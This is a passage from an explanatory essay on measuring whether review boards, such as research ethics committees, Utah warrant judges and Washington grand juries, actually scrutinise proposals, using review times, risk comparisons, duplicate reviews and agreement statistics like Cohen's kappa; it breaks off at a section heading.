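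Published studies have used weaker checks. Dixon-Woods and colleagues had one researcher code all the documents, while an independent coder blindly coded a random sample of about a tenth and found no significant discrepancies. At the Thai committee, three office employees who had no vote on it extracted the data and cross-checked one another's work. Cross-checking guards against copying errors, but the employees took the ethical issues from the reviewers' own forms, so they did not independently judge how serious each issue was.

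The coders' raw rate of agreement can be misleading. Suppose 90% of requests are paperwork. Two coders who hand out labels at random in that proportion will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If coders would agree on 82% of requests by chance and they agree on 91%, their kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement. They would need clearer rules before anyone relied on their count.

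### Is the work done in the revisions?

Dixon-Woods and colleagues sorted the requests that five English committees made about 210 applications into changes to documents, changes to procedures and demands for further information. Their figures for 2012 and 2013 add up to 1,325 requests. About 63% were for changes to documents, 31% for further information, and only 6% for changes to the study's procedures, such as its design or how it obtained consent.

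Committees asked for some revision to 90% of applications but for a change of procedure in only 25%. The 25% figure better indicates how often they altered the research, but it may be too low, because some document changes must have revealed risks and some questions must have led researchers to change their plans. The records were also incomplete, with full documents for only 64% of applications to the six committees in the first period and 52% in the second.

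In 2012 the committees raised concerns about the care of participants in 81% of the applications, but asked for procedural changes in only 22%. The researchers' answers may have settled many of these concerns, or members may have raised them and then let them go.

A board could request changes to every proposal and still miss the dangerous ones, so a long list of corrections doesn't prove that its review was careful. Dixon-Woods and colleagues found that committees sometimes sent back applications whose problems were minor enough for conditional approval. They cite earlier research suggesting that committees see listing issues as a way to show their diligence.

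The Israeli committee's revisions also varied in importance. It made 190 requests across 134 approved studies, and 40 of them were for simple standard statements in the consent form. In ten others, which were far more important to the soldiers, it required a warning that the study might uncover a medical problem that could end a soldier's current training assignment.

The best way to check whether revisions help is to compare documents before and after review. Gray and colleagues did this for consent forms, which the boards had changed more than anything else. According to the National Academies' summary, the boards often modified the forms, but the revised forms were not significantly more readable or complete on average than the originals. Yet at least 96% of the board members and researchers interviewed thought that review had protected participants at least to some extent.

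This is strong evidence against treating every edited consent form as a benefit to participants. Some edits may still have been valuable, because an average can hide a few forms in which the board added a vital warning. The study is also half a century old, and it measured only the forms, not what participants understood or whether the research became safer. Someone repeating it today could have readers score both versions without knowing which came first, and ask potential participants to explain the risks after reading one version.

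People have argued over the same defence for the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which decides in secret whether the government may conduct surveillance for intelligence purposes. Critics have called the court a rubber stamp because it approves nearly every application. In 2013 its presiding judge responded with a letter about how many applications had changed substantively before approval.

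The letter is a fair answer to the claim that the judges sign whatever the government first sends them, because a board that regularly makes applicants change the substance of their requests isn't approving them unread. But a critic can accept the judge's count and still doubt that the court protects people well, since a substantive change might narrow the surveillance or might only supply a missing fact so that the same surveillance can go ahead. The court usually hears only from the government, and outsiders can't read the applications to see which kind of change was made. The dispute would be much easier to settle if independent coders with security clearance compared the first and final versions and published how many changes had reduced the surveillance.

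### Do the changes fall on the proposals that need them?

Counting substantive changes has the same weakness as counting refusals, because a board could reach any total by picking proposals at random. So we have to look at which proposals it changed.

Some evidence suggests that committees concentrate on riskier research. According to the yearly figures in *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?*, the Thai committee raised issues about risks and benefits in 57% of new clinical studies and 27% of non-clinical ones. It deferred about 13% of the clinical studies and 1% of the others.

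Adams and colleagues found that the same committee was also more demanding about studies of refugees, migrant workers and other minority groups. It asked for clarification or revision on risks and benefits in 61% of these studies, compared with 37% of all studies. The gap was much smaller for minor typing errors (30% and 24%), so the committee was not simply writing longer letters about minority groups. But three-quarters of the minority-group studies were clinical, so this finding partly overlaps with the one about clinical research.

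The British evidence is less clear. Dixon-Woods and colleagues found that committees authorised to review drug trials were much less likely to approve an application at first review. But approval did not depend on what share of a committee's studies tested an intervention in patients' care, and all the factors they examined together explained only 5% of the variation in decisions. One committee sent back 25% of its applications in 2012, when the average was 62%. Some of this variation may come from committees' habits, though the researchers did not measure how risky each application was.

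An ethics officer for the committees read each application before the meeting and noted any problems that might prevent approval. Among 100 applications with full records, the officers found an average of 3.2 problems in those the committees approved at first review, about 5 in those they sent back and 6.9 in those they refused. The committees' decisions therefore depended to some extent on the contents of the applications.

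The officers found nothing likely to prevent approval in 22 of the 100 applications, but the committees sent back 12 of these (55%). They sent back or refused 79% of the others. The officers may have missed problems that the committees caught, and one of the 12 was plainly incomplete. The two judgements were also not fully independent, because officers could discuss their findings with the committee. Still, these committees seem to have returned many applications that an experienced reader thought were ready.

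None of these comparisons shows whether a board can tell a flawed study from a sound one of the same kind. A committee that adds the same safeguards to every drug trial will look attentive to risk even if nobody reads the protocols. A better test would have outside readers examine the first versions of, say, 200 equally risky trials without seeing the board's letters. If they found that 40 of the trials lacked a safeguard required by the board's criteria, we could check how the board had treated each group. Making 30 of those 40 trials (75%) add the safeguard, while ordering serious changes to only 16 of the 160 sound ones (10%), would suggest that the board can tell them apart. Similar percentages for both groups would point to rubber-stamping.

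## Test the records the board already holds

Having outside readers judge 200 first drafts takes a lot of expert time. Many boards already record how long each review took, who did it and how it ended, and anyone with access to those records can run four quicker tests. Did reviewers spend enough time to read each file, and more time on longer files? Did they intervene more often on riskier proposals? Did reviewers with similar cases refuse a similar share of them? Did refusals rise when worse proposals started to arrive?

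### Was there time to read the file?

Police in Utah apply for search warrants through a computer system that logs to the second when the officer submits an affidavit, when the judge first opens it and when the judge decides. De Figueiredo and colleagues obtained the logs of 33,465 reviews by about 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020.

Judges approved 93% of the warrant applications on first submission and 98% eventually, or 90% and 97% counting withdrawn applications. The median review took three minutes, and about one approval in ten took under a minute. Electronic filing is probably not the reason for the speed, because the researchers cite a 1985 study in which Van Duizend and others watched 84 warrant proceedings and found a median of two minutes and twelve seconds.

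The researchers compared the length of each approved affidavit with the time the judge took, to find out whether the judge could have read it. The median affidavit had 979 words. An average adult, who reads non-fiction at 238 words a minute, would need just over four minutes to read it. Judges probably read legal text faster, so the researchers also tried speeds of 350 to 650 words a minute. Many approvals were too quick even at 650 words a minute, and the researchers concluded that judges had skimmed or not finished at least half of the affidavits they approved.

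The recorded times are more likely to overstate than understate how long the judges spent on a review. The clock starts when the judge opens the file, runs through any interruption and includes the time it takes to prepare and sign the warrant. Some judges said that the software had thrown them out in the middle of a review. The researchers found no sign that this restarted the clock, but they admit that their data might not have shown it.

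A quick approval may be innocent if the application follows a familiar template or the reviewer has seen an earlier version. The researchers removed such cases and recalculated the median.

| Approvals counted | Median time (minutes:seconds) |
|---|---|
| All | 2:50 |
| Without drink-driving cases, which are short and much alike | 3:11 |
| First submissions only | 2:53 |
| Without affidavits that closely resemble another one | 2:38 |

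None of these changes made much difference. But the last check is weaker than it looks, because it drops every affidavit in a batch of near-copies, including the first, which the judge had most reason to read slowly. A better check would compare how long the same judge spent on the first affidavit in a batch and on the later ones. If the judge was quick only on the later ones, familiarity would be a good explanation.

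Judges also told the researchers that much of an affidavit doesn't need reading. Every form has 188 words of standard text, and officers add a passage about their own experience. When the researchers used a language model to pick out the facts of each case, the median length fell to 465 words. An average adult could read that in just under two minutes, so in a typical case a judge who went straight to the facts had time to read them all. This is the best defence of the judges, since they could have reviewed an affidavit without reading it in full.

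Skipping is risky, though, because the limits of the search are in another part of the form. One judge took 39 seconds to approve a warrant for "[a] rose gold iPhone". The officer had apparently filled in the wrong boxes, and the warrant named no owner and no place. Taken literally, it let the police seize anybody's rose gold iPhone with a clear case and a broken screen protector.

#### Longer files, longer reviews?

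A reviewer who reads each file should take longer over a longer one. In Utah, the correlation between an affidavit's length and the time taken to approve it was 0.069, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. It was 0.066 when the length included only the facts. The researchers call this effectively zero.

That reading is too harsh. A correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, and a few extreme values can distort it. One approval in the data took 43 hours, presumably because the judge opened the file and then did something else. When the researchers adjusted for the judge's background, the district, the date and the type of warrant, every ten extra words added about a second to the review time. That is 600 words a minute, roughly as fast as people scan a page for particular words.

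Median review time also rises with median length across types of crime. Warrants for motor-vehicle offences had a median of 659 words and took 1:58, those for violent crime 1,190 words and 3:17, and those for vice offences 1,416 words and 3:49. The researchers stress that the times for most types of crime are within a minute of each other. Even so, judges typically seem to have spent more time on the longer types of application. A board that runs this test should compare median times for short, medium and long files, because one forgotten file cannot distort a median.

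Individual cases can be more damning than averages. Excluding drink-driving cases and resubmissions, judges approved 1,863 warrants within a minute. These affidavits were no shorter than the rest, with a median of 1,008 words. The researchers read 40 of them, including one with nearly 2,700 words of dense facts supporting a no-knock night-time raid. The judge approved it in 46 seconds and would have had to read about 3,500 words a minute to finish it in that time.

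The researchers also read 231 approved warrants chosen at random. They report that, as they had expected, most were justified and a few were bad. In one of the bad ones, officers who had found a stolen gun under a car seat got permission to take DNA from two suspects, although the affidavit did not explain what the DNA was for. The researchers don't say how many were bad, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often bad warrants are approved.

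Some of the evidence favours the judges. Refusals took a median of 6:54, more than twice as long as approvals. Judges spend part of that time writing the reason for the refusal, but the longer time also fits a judge who skims until something looks wrong and then slows down. de Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that the judges are not pure rubber stamps and probably stop the worst applications, while missing subtler faults. Máximo Langer, who reviewed the study for the legal journal Jotwell, finds its concerns persuasive, although nobody knows how long a proper review should take.

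A very short review time can show that a judge did not read a particular file, but a long one doesn't show that the judge read it, because the judge may have been interrupted. The test also needs logged times. Judges were shocked when the researchers told them that some reviews took less than a minute, so asking reviewers how long they spend would be a poor substitute. If an ethics committee's members download protocols and read them at home, even a log of the website would miss most of the reading.

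### Do decisions follow risk?

Suppose a board decided on 200 proposals last year, and independent raters judge 100 of them high-risk and 100 low-risk. The board refused two of the high-risk proposals and none of the others.

That split is encouraging, but chance could easily have produced it. Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. If the board had refused two proposals at random, the probability that both were high-risk would be 100/200 × 99/199, or about 0.25, and the probability that both were low-risk would be the same. Adding the two gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.5, so random refusals would produce a split this uneven about half the time.

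The result doesn't count against the board either, because two refusals are too few to show anything. Even if every refused proposal were high-risk, it would take six refusals to bring the p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. At a refusal rate of 1%, the board would have to review about 600 proposals to reach six.

Substantive conditions are more common, so they make a better test. For example, coders who did not know the risk ratings might find that the board imposed such conditions on 40 of the high-risk proposals and 10 of the low-risk ones.

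| | High-risk (100) | Low-risk (100) | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 2 | 0 | about 0.5 |
| Substantive condition | 40 | 10 | below 0.00001 |

The odds that the board attaches a condition are 40 to 60 for a high-risk proposal and 10 to 90 for a low-risk one. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 6, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.8 to 13, so chance is no longer a plausible explanation. This board has the same two refusals as before, and a review of those alone would have missed the evidence that it treats risky proposals differently.

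To check whether the board attaches the same standard safeguard to every high-risk study, someone could compare the wording of its letters. The Utah researchers compared affidavits in much the same way, using Jaccard similarity, which divides what two texts share by everything they contain together. Forty nearly identical letters of conditions may have come from a template. If each letter instead deals with a particular feature of its study, somebody probably read the protocol.

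The risk ratings need to come from outside the board, or the test becomes circular. Members who have just imposed a condition on a proposal are likely to think of it as risky, and may rate it that way. A few such ratings can greatly inflate the odds ratio. If a board ignores risk and imposes conditions on 25 of 100 high-risk proposals and 25 of 100 low-risk ones, the true odds ratio is 1. Suppose members then reclassify 15 of the low-risk proposals that received conditions as high-risk. The high-risk group now has 115 proposals, 40 of them with conditions, and the low-risk group has 85, 10 of them with conditions. The odds ratio has risen to 4, although the board's decisions have not changed.

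The raters should therefore be outsiders who see only the first version of each proposal. If that costs too much, the board can use a category fixed before review, such as whether the study tests a drug, as a rough substitute. The applicant's own risk rating is less useful, because applicants who want quick approval have a reason to set it low.

### Does the result depend on who reviews?

When reviewers take turns, chance should give each of them a similar mix of cases over time. If one approves everything and another approves 80%, the two would decide at least 20% of the applications differently. The gap between their approval rates is only the minimum disagreement. The actual disagreement may be much higher, because two reviewers who each refuse 7% could be refusing entirely different applications. Measuring it would require both reviewers to decide the same cases.

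Within the same district, some Utah judges approved nearly 100% of applications and others less than 80%. In the most extreme cases, the slowest judge took nine or ten times as long over approvals as the quickest. Each additional year on the bench was associated with about 13 seconds less per review.

Some of the spread in approval rates must be luck. Some judges in the study had made little more than 30 decisions. A judge who refuses 7% of applications in the long run has about a one-in-sixty chance of refusing six or more out of 30, an approval rate of 80% or lower. Among dozens of judges, one or two might do so by chance. A simple way to allow for this is to shuffle the judges' names among the cases in each district and month, recalculate the approval rates, and repeat this a thousand times. If the real spread is wider than nearly all of the shuffled ones, luck alone doesn't explain it.

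Luck also explains some records with no refusals, but not the long ones. Most of the judges refused at least 4% or 5% of applications. A judge with a true refusal rate of 4% has a 13% chance of approving 50 in a row and about one chance in 200,000 of approving 300 in a row. If a judge approved 300 in a row while colleagues on the same rota refused their usual share, that would be strong evidence that at least this judge was approving applications regardless of their merits.

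The Utah data have two weaknesses. First, the courts do not keep refused affidavits, so the data lack the name of the judge who refused each application. De Figueiredo and colleagues assigned each refusal to the judge on call at the time, though they know that some applications went to someone else. They left out two of the eight districts because a backup judge stepped in too often there for this method to work. Second, the judges' caseloads were not random, since some officers wait for a judge they prefer. A lenient judge may therefore attract weaker applications, in which case the approval rates would understate how much the judges differ.

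The researchers also found that approval varied with the judges' careers. The odds of approval were about 0.4 times as high for judges with a law degree as for those without one, and about 0.7 times as high for former prosecutors as for other judges. When most warrants are approved, a large difference in odds can be a small difference in approval rates. If judges without a law degree approved 97% of warrants, an odds ratio of 0.4 would mean that judges with one approved about 93%. That difference still matters, because the person whose home the police want to search can't choose the judge.

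de Figueiredo and colleagues take the differences between judges as evidence against rubber-stamping, because judges who signed everything would all have the same approval rate. This does rule out a system in which every judge signs everything. It doesn't show that the stricter judges refuse the right applications, since one who refused at random could look just as strict. The researchers find such behaviour hard to imagine in a judge, and they are probably right, but a committee under pressure to look rigorous might be more tempted.

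The lists that officers file of what they found in a search could also help. If searches approved by strict judges turn up the expected evidence more often than those approved by lenient judges, the strict judges are probably weeding out weak applications. If the success rates are the same, their strictness may be adding delay without improving the searches. The researchers say they are studying these lists.

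### Do refusals rise when worse proposals arrive?

Sometimes the proposals that reach a board suddenly get worse while the review rules stay the same. If the board is reading them, it should reject more or require more changes.

Something like this may have happened to the federal grand juries in Washington in 2025. A grand jury is a panel of citizens that meets in secret and decides whether prosecutors have enough evidence to charge someone with a serious crime. The standard is probable cause, the same as for a search warrant, and the jurors normally hear only the prosecutor's side. For decades they almost never refused to indict. According to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Track Failed Indictments as DOJ Falls Under Scrutiny* (2026), the highest count in the last ten years of published federal data was 23 refusals in 2007, when the authorities started 68,413 criminal cases, or about one refusal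 for every 3,000 cases.

A former grand juror, writing for Marquette University Law School, recalls that the few votes against an indictment almost never came close to blocking it. Some jurors were sceptical of the police, but the panel voted to indict if the government had evidence on each element of the crime.

In August 2025 President Trump ordered a surge of federal agents and troops into Washington. The Associated Press' *More rebukes for prosecutors* (2025) reports that by 2 September grand jurors there had refused to indict at least seven times in five cases. Nobody has published how many indictments prosecutors sought in those weeks, but even a generous guess of 1,000 rules out chance. At the 2007 rate, 1,000 attempts would produce about a third of one refusal on average, and the probability of refusals in five or more separate cases would be less than one in 30,000. The 2007 rate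 is a little too low, because some of the 68,413 cases probably never went to a grand jury, but doubling it would still leave the probability below one in 1,000.

So the old approval rate did not mean that grand jurors would indict anyone. The usual explanation is that prosecutors brought only strong cases, and there are signs that this changed. The ABA Journal reports that Jeanine Pirro, the city's chief federal prosecutor, ordered her staff to file the stiffest possible charges in every case. Evidence that supports a minor charge may be too weak for a serious one. Grand jurors would not approve a felony charge against a man accused of throwing a sandwich at a federal agent. Prosecutors reduced the charge to a misdemeanour, and a trial jury acquitted him. In another case, a grand jury refused three times to indict a woman accused of assaulting an FBI agent. In Lawfare, a former prosecutor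 and a public defender call even one such refusal nearly unheard of.

But the jurors may have changed as well. The surge took place in their own city, and some may have wanted to protest it regardless of the evidence. In February 2026 a Washington grand jury refused to indict six Democratic members of Congress over a video that urged soldiers not to obey illegal orders. CBS News' *U.S. Attorney's Office drops effort to indict 6 Democratic lawmakers* reports that the vote was unanimous and suggests that grand jurors are growing wary of politically motivated cases. A former prosecutor quoted in The Independent's *Jeanine Pirro’s inability to indict Democrats seen as a ‘stunning’ failure* blames both the public's loss of trust in the U.S. Attorney's Office and the office's inexperienced and overworked lawyers.

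The episode is a good sign for grand juries if the jurors were reacting to weak evidence. But they may have been reacting to the people who brought the cases, in which case refusals could have risen without jurors getting any better at telling strong cases from weak ones. The sandwich acquittal fits the weak-evidence explanation, but the trial jurors came from the same city and may have shared the grand jurors' feelings.

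One way to separate the two would be to check whether the same grand juries indicted as usual in ordinary cases, such as bank robberies, during the same weeks. If they did, general hostility to prosecutors is an unlikely cause. Having lawyers from elsewhere read the evidence without knowing the outcome would help more, but grand jury proceedings are secret. Federal courts have begun to track refusals, but that won't show how many weak cases the jurors approved.

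A board with open files can do much better. Rearranging the earlier formula for the share of proposals a board acts on gives:

share acted on = false-alarm rate + base rate × (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If the base rate rises and the board's habits stay the same, the share acted on should rise by the change in the base rate times the gap between the two other rates. Dividing the change in the share acted on by the change in the base rate therefore gives the gap, which is the sign that the board can tell sound proposals from unsound ones.

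Suppose a hospital's ethics committee starts to take proposals from a new clinic whose staff have little research experience. Outside readers review random samples of proposals from the year before and the year after, and estimate that the share with serious flaws rose from 5% to 15%. Over the same period, the share the committee acted on rose from 12.5% to 17.5%. The share acted on rose by 5 points while the share with serious flaws rose by 10, so the detection rate is 50 points above the false-alarm rate. The formula then gives a false-alarm rate of 10% and a detection rate of 60%. If the committee had sent back proposals without regard to their merits, the share it acted on would have stayed at 12.5%.

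The estimate is rough unless the samples are large. With 200 proposals read from each year, the ten-point rise in the base rate could be anything from about 4 to 16 points. The method also fails if the committee changed its behaviour when the new clinic joined, for instance by reading strangers' proposals more suspiciously than colleagues'. One check is to compare the share of established researchers' proposals that the committee acted on before and after the clinic joined. If those proposals were as good as before, the share should not have changed.

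## Send the same proposal to separate panels

If one panel refuses 10% of its proposals and another refuses 2%, the first may be stricter, or it may have received worse proposals. Existing records seldom show which is true, but a duplicate review does, because both panels judge the same proposals.

### How to set one up

Testers can send one proposal to many panels, or many proposals to two panels each. Sending one proposal to a dozen panels shows how much the decision depends on which panel reviews it. Testing whether panels tell sound proposals from unsound ones requires a range of proposals, but only two panels for each.

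A random sample is inefficient when refusals are rare. If a panel refused 20 of 1,000 proposals last year, a random sample of 100 would contain about two refusals. It is better to send a second panel all 20 refused proposals, mixed with 80 chosen at random from the 980 approved ones. If the second panel refuses 10 of the 20 and only 1 of the 80, the two panels are clearly responding to some of the same features of the proposals. Like the outside readers, the second panel should receive the version that the applicant first submitted.

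Keeping the panels unaware of each other takes planning. Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016), in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, describe what they believed to be the first blinded test of consistency among British ethics committees since the country adopted a single application process in 2004. The Health Research Authority asked 88 committees whether they would accept a disguised duplicate at some point, and 27 agreed. It then looked for committees that did not share an administrative coordinator, because a coordinator serving two committees would see the same application twice. The researchers picked the 12 of these whose meetings they could attend. The applications went in through the ordinary online system.

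Even so, four coordinators recognised the duplicate. The Authority told them about the test so that the members would remain unaware of it. Giving each copy a different title might have made the duplicate harder to recognise.

The applicant's answers need the same care, because a good answer can change a verdict. Gale and colleagues standardised their written replies by defending the features of the trial they wanted to test and conceding everything else. Their spoken answers were harder to control, because a researcher attended six of the meetings and four other committees telephoned with questions.

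Somebody must also decide beforehand which panel's decision, if any, will be binding. In this test no decision was binding, and the researchers planned to apply again to a single committee before starting the trial. If testers use a live application, one panel's decision has to be binding. The other panel may find a danger that the binding one missed, so the testers need a way to pass the warning on before the study begins.

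In some countries, separate committees already review the same proposal, so no experiment is needed. In India, ethics committees still review a multi-centre trial separately at each hospital that takes part. Comparing their decision letters would take little effort, but the committees may not be independent. In a 2026 survey, *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India*, 82% of committee members thought that a committee that has approved a trial should communicate with the committees at the other sites. Where committees do this, they may agree only because the later ones copied the first.

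### One trial, twelve committees

Gale and colleagues submitted a proposal for a real trial in premature babies. Some doctors stop milk feeds while a premature baby has a blood transfusion and others continue them, and nobody knows which is safer. The worry is necrotising enterocolitis, a gut disease that affects about one in 20 very premature babies and kills about a third of those who get it. The trial would randomly assign about 4,500 babies to one practice or the other.

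To make the trial cheaper and faster, the researchers had given it four features that a committee might question:

- It took all its data from existing electronic patient records.
- The information sheet for parents was only two pages long.
- The sheet suggested that babies outside the trial might face more risk than babies in it.
- Consent was opt-out, so staff would enrol a baby unless the parents objected.

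Nine committees approved the trial after asking for changes. Three refused it because of the opt-out consent, which one called "recruitment without consent".

Judging by the committees' letters, four of the other nine raised no concern, and five asked for better records or a fuller justification and then accepted the plan. One of those five first wrote that opting out "does not seem to be ethical", but changed its mind after the researchers sent more evidence. The committee that refused outright never received a written defence. Some of the disagreement may therefore have come from procedure, because one committee decided before it had heard the arguments that persuaded another.

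The committees agreed more on the other features. None objected to the use of electronic records. Ten objected to the sentence about extra risk outside the trial, which several thought might pressure parents, and those that kept corresponding accepted a milder version. Complaints about the information sheet conflicted. One committee wanted it rewritten to follow the national guidance, in case it left something out, while another found the two pages too long and complex.

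These committees were not rubber-stamping. British committees refuse about 5% of applications. If they chose which ones at random, three or more of the twelve would refuse this trial only about 2% of the time, and the ones that refused would have no reason to share the same objection. But an applicant with this trial would have faced roughly a one-in-four chance of refusal, depending on which committee had a free slot. That estimate is imprecise because it comes from only twelve committees, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 57%.

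The committees that volunteered may also have been unusual. Sixty-one of the 88 committees declined and gave no reason. Those that accepted may have been more confident of their reviewing, and their chairs knew that a test was coming. The testers also had a stake in the result. They had designed the trial and favoured opt-out consent, and they interpreted the refusals as a failure to give enough weight to the parents and health workers who had helped to plan the trial. Testers with no view on the consent question would have been better able to judge who was right.

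### When the committees know it is a test

The Health Research Authority also runs exercises called Shared Ethical Debates. With the researchers' permission, it sends around twenty committees a real application that has already received a decision. Each committee discusses it at an ordinary meeting and returns its minutes. The members know it is an exercise, and they can't question the applicants.

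Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, analysed two of these exercises. In one, 15 committees reviewed a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections. In the other, 20 committees reviewed a study of "safer sleep boxes" for newborn babies who share a bed with their parents. The share of committee pairs that gave the same verdict allows a simple comparison with the blinded test, where 39 of the 66 possible pairs agreed.

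| Proposal | Did members know? | Verdicts | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding during transfusions | No | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 59% |
| Herbal medicine | Yes | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 49% |
| Sleep boxes | Yes | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 61% |

The last two rows show first decisions, and Trace and Kolstoe think the final ones would probably have been different if the committees could have talked to the researchers. Two-thirds of the committees in the herbal exercise worried about side effects or worsening infections. The applicants had tried to address these concerns and might have settled them in a short conversation. Knowing about the test also seems to have changed how committees behaved. Some apparently overcompensated with long lists of comments, while others said curiously little.

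Two committees can reach the same verdict for different reasons, so Trace and Kolstoe compared the problems that the committees raised. The 15 committees in the herbal exercise made 315 comments, which the researchers grouped into 130 themes. More than half the committees raised the same eight themes. Most of the remaining themes were administrative, and 37 of them concerned the information sheet.

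The researchers turned this into a consistency score. A "top theme" is one that more than half the committees raised, and a committee's score is the fraction of the themes it raised that were top themes. The average score was 0.23 for the herbal exercise, 0.35 for the sleep boxes and 0.32 for the blinded test, whose published minutes the researchers also analysed. Only one committee across all three scored above 0.5.

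The low scores are good evidence that committees spend much of their time on points that other committees don't think worth raising. But the score can be a badly misleading measure of a single committee. In the herbal exercise, the top scorer raised four of the eight top themes and only nine themes in all, for a score of 0.44. Another committee raised seven of the eight but scored 0.19, which was below average, because it was more thorough and raised 37 themes in all. A committee that alone noticed a lethal dose would get a lower score for raising it, while typing errors and formatting counted as a top theme in the sleep-box exercise.

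A more useful comparison would include only the remarks that outside readers judge to identify a real and serious flaw. Suppose two panels review the same 50 proposals. Panel A finds 12 serious flaws, panel B finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. Panel A found 6 of the 10 flaws that B found, which suggests that it finds about 60% of all serious flaws. If so, the 12 it found are about 60% of the total, which is therefore about 20. The two panels found 16 between them, so both missed about four.

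Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many turn up in a second. The method works only if the flaws one panel finds are no easier than average for the other to find. In practice, some flaws are more obvious than others, and both panels will tend to find the obvious ones. The true number missed is then higher than four, and the method overstates the share of flaws each panel finds.

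### 150 animal protocols, reviewed twice

Plous and Herzog (2001) ran the best-known duplicate review, reported in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*. They randomly sampled 50 American animal-use committees and asked each for the last three protocols on animal behaviour it had reviewed. Each of the 150 protocols then went to a second committee in the sample, which could approve it as written, approve it with conditions, defer the decision or reject it.

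The first and second verdicts were statistically unrelated. *Consistency of judgements on animal research protocols* (2001), a report on the study in *Animal Welfare*, says agreement was no better than chance however severe the procedures were. The second verdicts were also harsher. *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions* (Hansen, Goodman and Chandna, 2012) reports that the committees had approved 98% of their own protocols and rated them much more favourably than outsiders did. Reviewers found 61% of the protocols hard to understand, poorly designed or unconvincing about why they needed that kind and number of animals.

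One explanation is that committees are lenient with colleagues. Hansen and colleagues, who list the animal-rights group PETA among their affiliations, favour this one. They counted the members of such committees at 21 leading American institutions and found that, on average, two-thirds were animal researchers, whose own protocols the same colleagues would later review. But they did not test whether committees with more researchers approve more proposals. The home committee may also have known things that were not in the proposal, such as how experienced the laboratory's staff were. And an outside committee was free to be harsh because its decision did not affect whether the experiment went ahead.

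Plous and Herzog acknowledged that their method might partly explain why the second opinions were harsher, but they found that it did not fully account for the lack of agreement. A repeat of the study could send every protocol to the home committee and two outside committees. If the outside committees agreed with each other but not with the home committee, the likely cause would be favouritism or local knowledge. If the outside committees also disagreed with each other, the problem would lie in the reviewing itself.

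A further result suggests that detailed criteria could reduce some of the disagreement. *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* (Varga, 2013) reports that the reviewers in this study disagreed about every aspect of the protocols they rated except how much pain the animals were likely to feel, the only aspect for which they had detailed criteria. Varga also describes a 1989 study by Dresser in which 32 committees reviewed four invented protocols. The committees generally agreed that the experiments should cause less pain, but agreed less on how to judge whether using animals was justified at all.

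### Measuring agreement when refusals are rare

Suppose two panels each approve 98% of proposals at random, without reading them. Both will approve a proposal 96.04% of the time (0.98 × 0.98), and both will refuse it 0.04% of the time (0.02 × 0.02). They will agree on about 96% of proposals, which could be mistaken for evidence that they judge proposals consistently.

Cohen's kappa, which corrected the agreement between coders for chance, can also be applied to this case. The observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 96%, so kappa is zero.

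But kappa becomes unstable when refusals are rare. If the two panels review 100 proposals and each refuses two, kappa depends entirely on how many refusals they have in common.

| Refusals in common | Raw agreement | Kappa | Specific agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1.00 | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| 1 | 98% | 0.49 | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| 0 | 96% | −0.02 | 0 of 4 (0%) |

A single proposal can change kappa from perfect to moderate, or from moderate to zero. If neither panel refuses any proposal, kappa is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero.

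Kappa also depends on how many proposals are flawed, even when the panels' accuracy stays the same. Suppose two panels each catch 80% of flawed proposals and wrongly act on 10% of sound ones, and their mistakes are independent. If half the proposals are flawed, their kappa is 0.49. If 2% are flawed, it is 0.10, which most readers would consider very poor. It falls because most of the proposals they act on are now false alarms, and the two panels seldom raise the same one. *Mobile health interventions for African adults with hypertension* (2026) reports a similar problem in literature screening, where kappa values for titles and abstracts were low, and attributes it partly to how few studies qualified.

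The last column of the table gives an alternative. Specific agreement, as *Reliability and Validity of the Chinese Version Appropriateness Evaluation Protocol* defines it for reviewers of hospital care, is the rate of agreement among the cases that at least one reviewer faults. For review boards that means:

specific agreement = proposals both panels refuse ÷ proposals at least one panel refuses

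Specific agreement is the share of proposals refused by at least one panel that were refused by both. It is simple to explain and leaves out the many proposals that both panels approved. It doesn't correct for chance, so it should be compared with the agreement expected from random refusals. Two panels that each refuse 2% of proposals at random would have a specific agreement of about 1%. If each panel refused 20 of 1,000 proposals and 10 of those were the same, their specific agreement would be 33%, far more than chance would produce. With only 100 proposals and two refusals per panel, there is only a 4% chance that random refusals would overlap at all.

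Specific agreement also depends on the share of proposals that are flawed. For the two panels that catch 80% of flaws, it falls from 57% when half the proposals are flawed to 11% when 2% are. The safest approach is therefore to report the four raw counts (both approve, both refuse, only A refuses, only B refuses) next to any summary figure, and to compare boards only if they receive similar proposals.

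When outside readers have estimated the base rate, duplicate reviews can do better and measure discrimination itself, the gap between a panel's detection rate and its false-alarm rate. If the panels' mistakes are independent, then:

share both act on − (share A acts on × share B acts on) = base rate × (1 − base rate) × A's gap × B's gap

Suppose 10% of proposals are flawed, each panel acts on 17%, and both act on the same 7.3%. By chance alone, both would act on 2.9%, so the excess is 4.4 percentage points. Dividing 0.044 by 0.1 × 0.9, the shares of flawed and sound proposals, gives 0.49. If the panels are equally good, the square root of 0.49 gives each panel's gap between the rates at which it acts on flawed and sound proposals, which is 0.7. A panel that acts on 80% of flawed proposals and 10% of sound ones would fit these figures.

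The formula also helps to interpret the animal-research study. Because the two gaps are multiplied, the excess is zero if either panel fails to distinguish sound proposals from unsound ones. If the home committees approved 98% of 150 protocols, they failed to approve only about three. Apart from the conditions attached to some approvals, their verdicts hardly varied, so there was little variation for the second verdicts to match. The result is equally compatible with outsiders who judged very well and home committees that hardly discriminated, or with outsiders who judged carelessly.

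### What the panels may share

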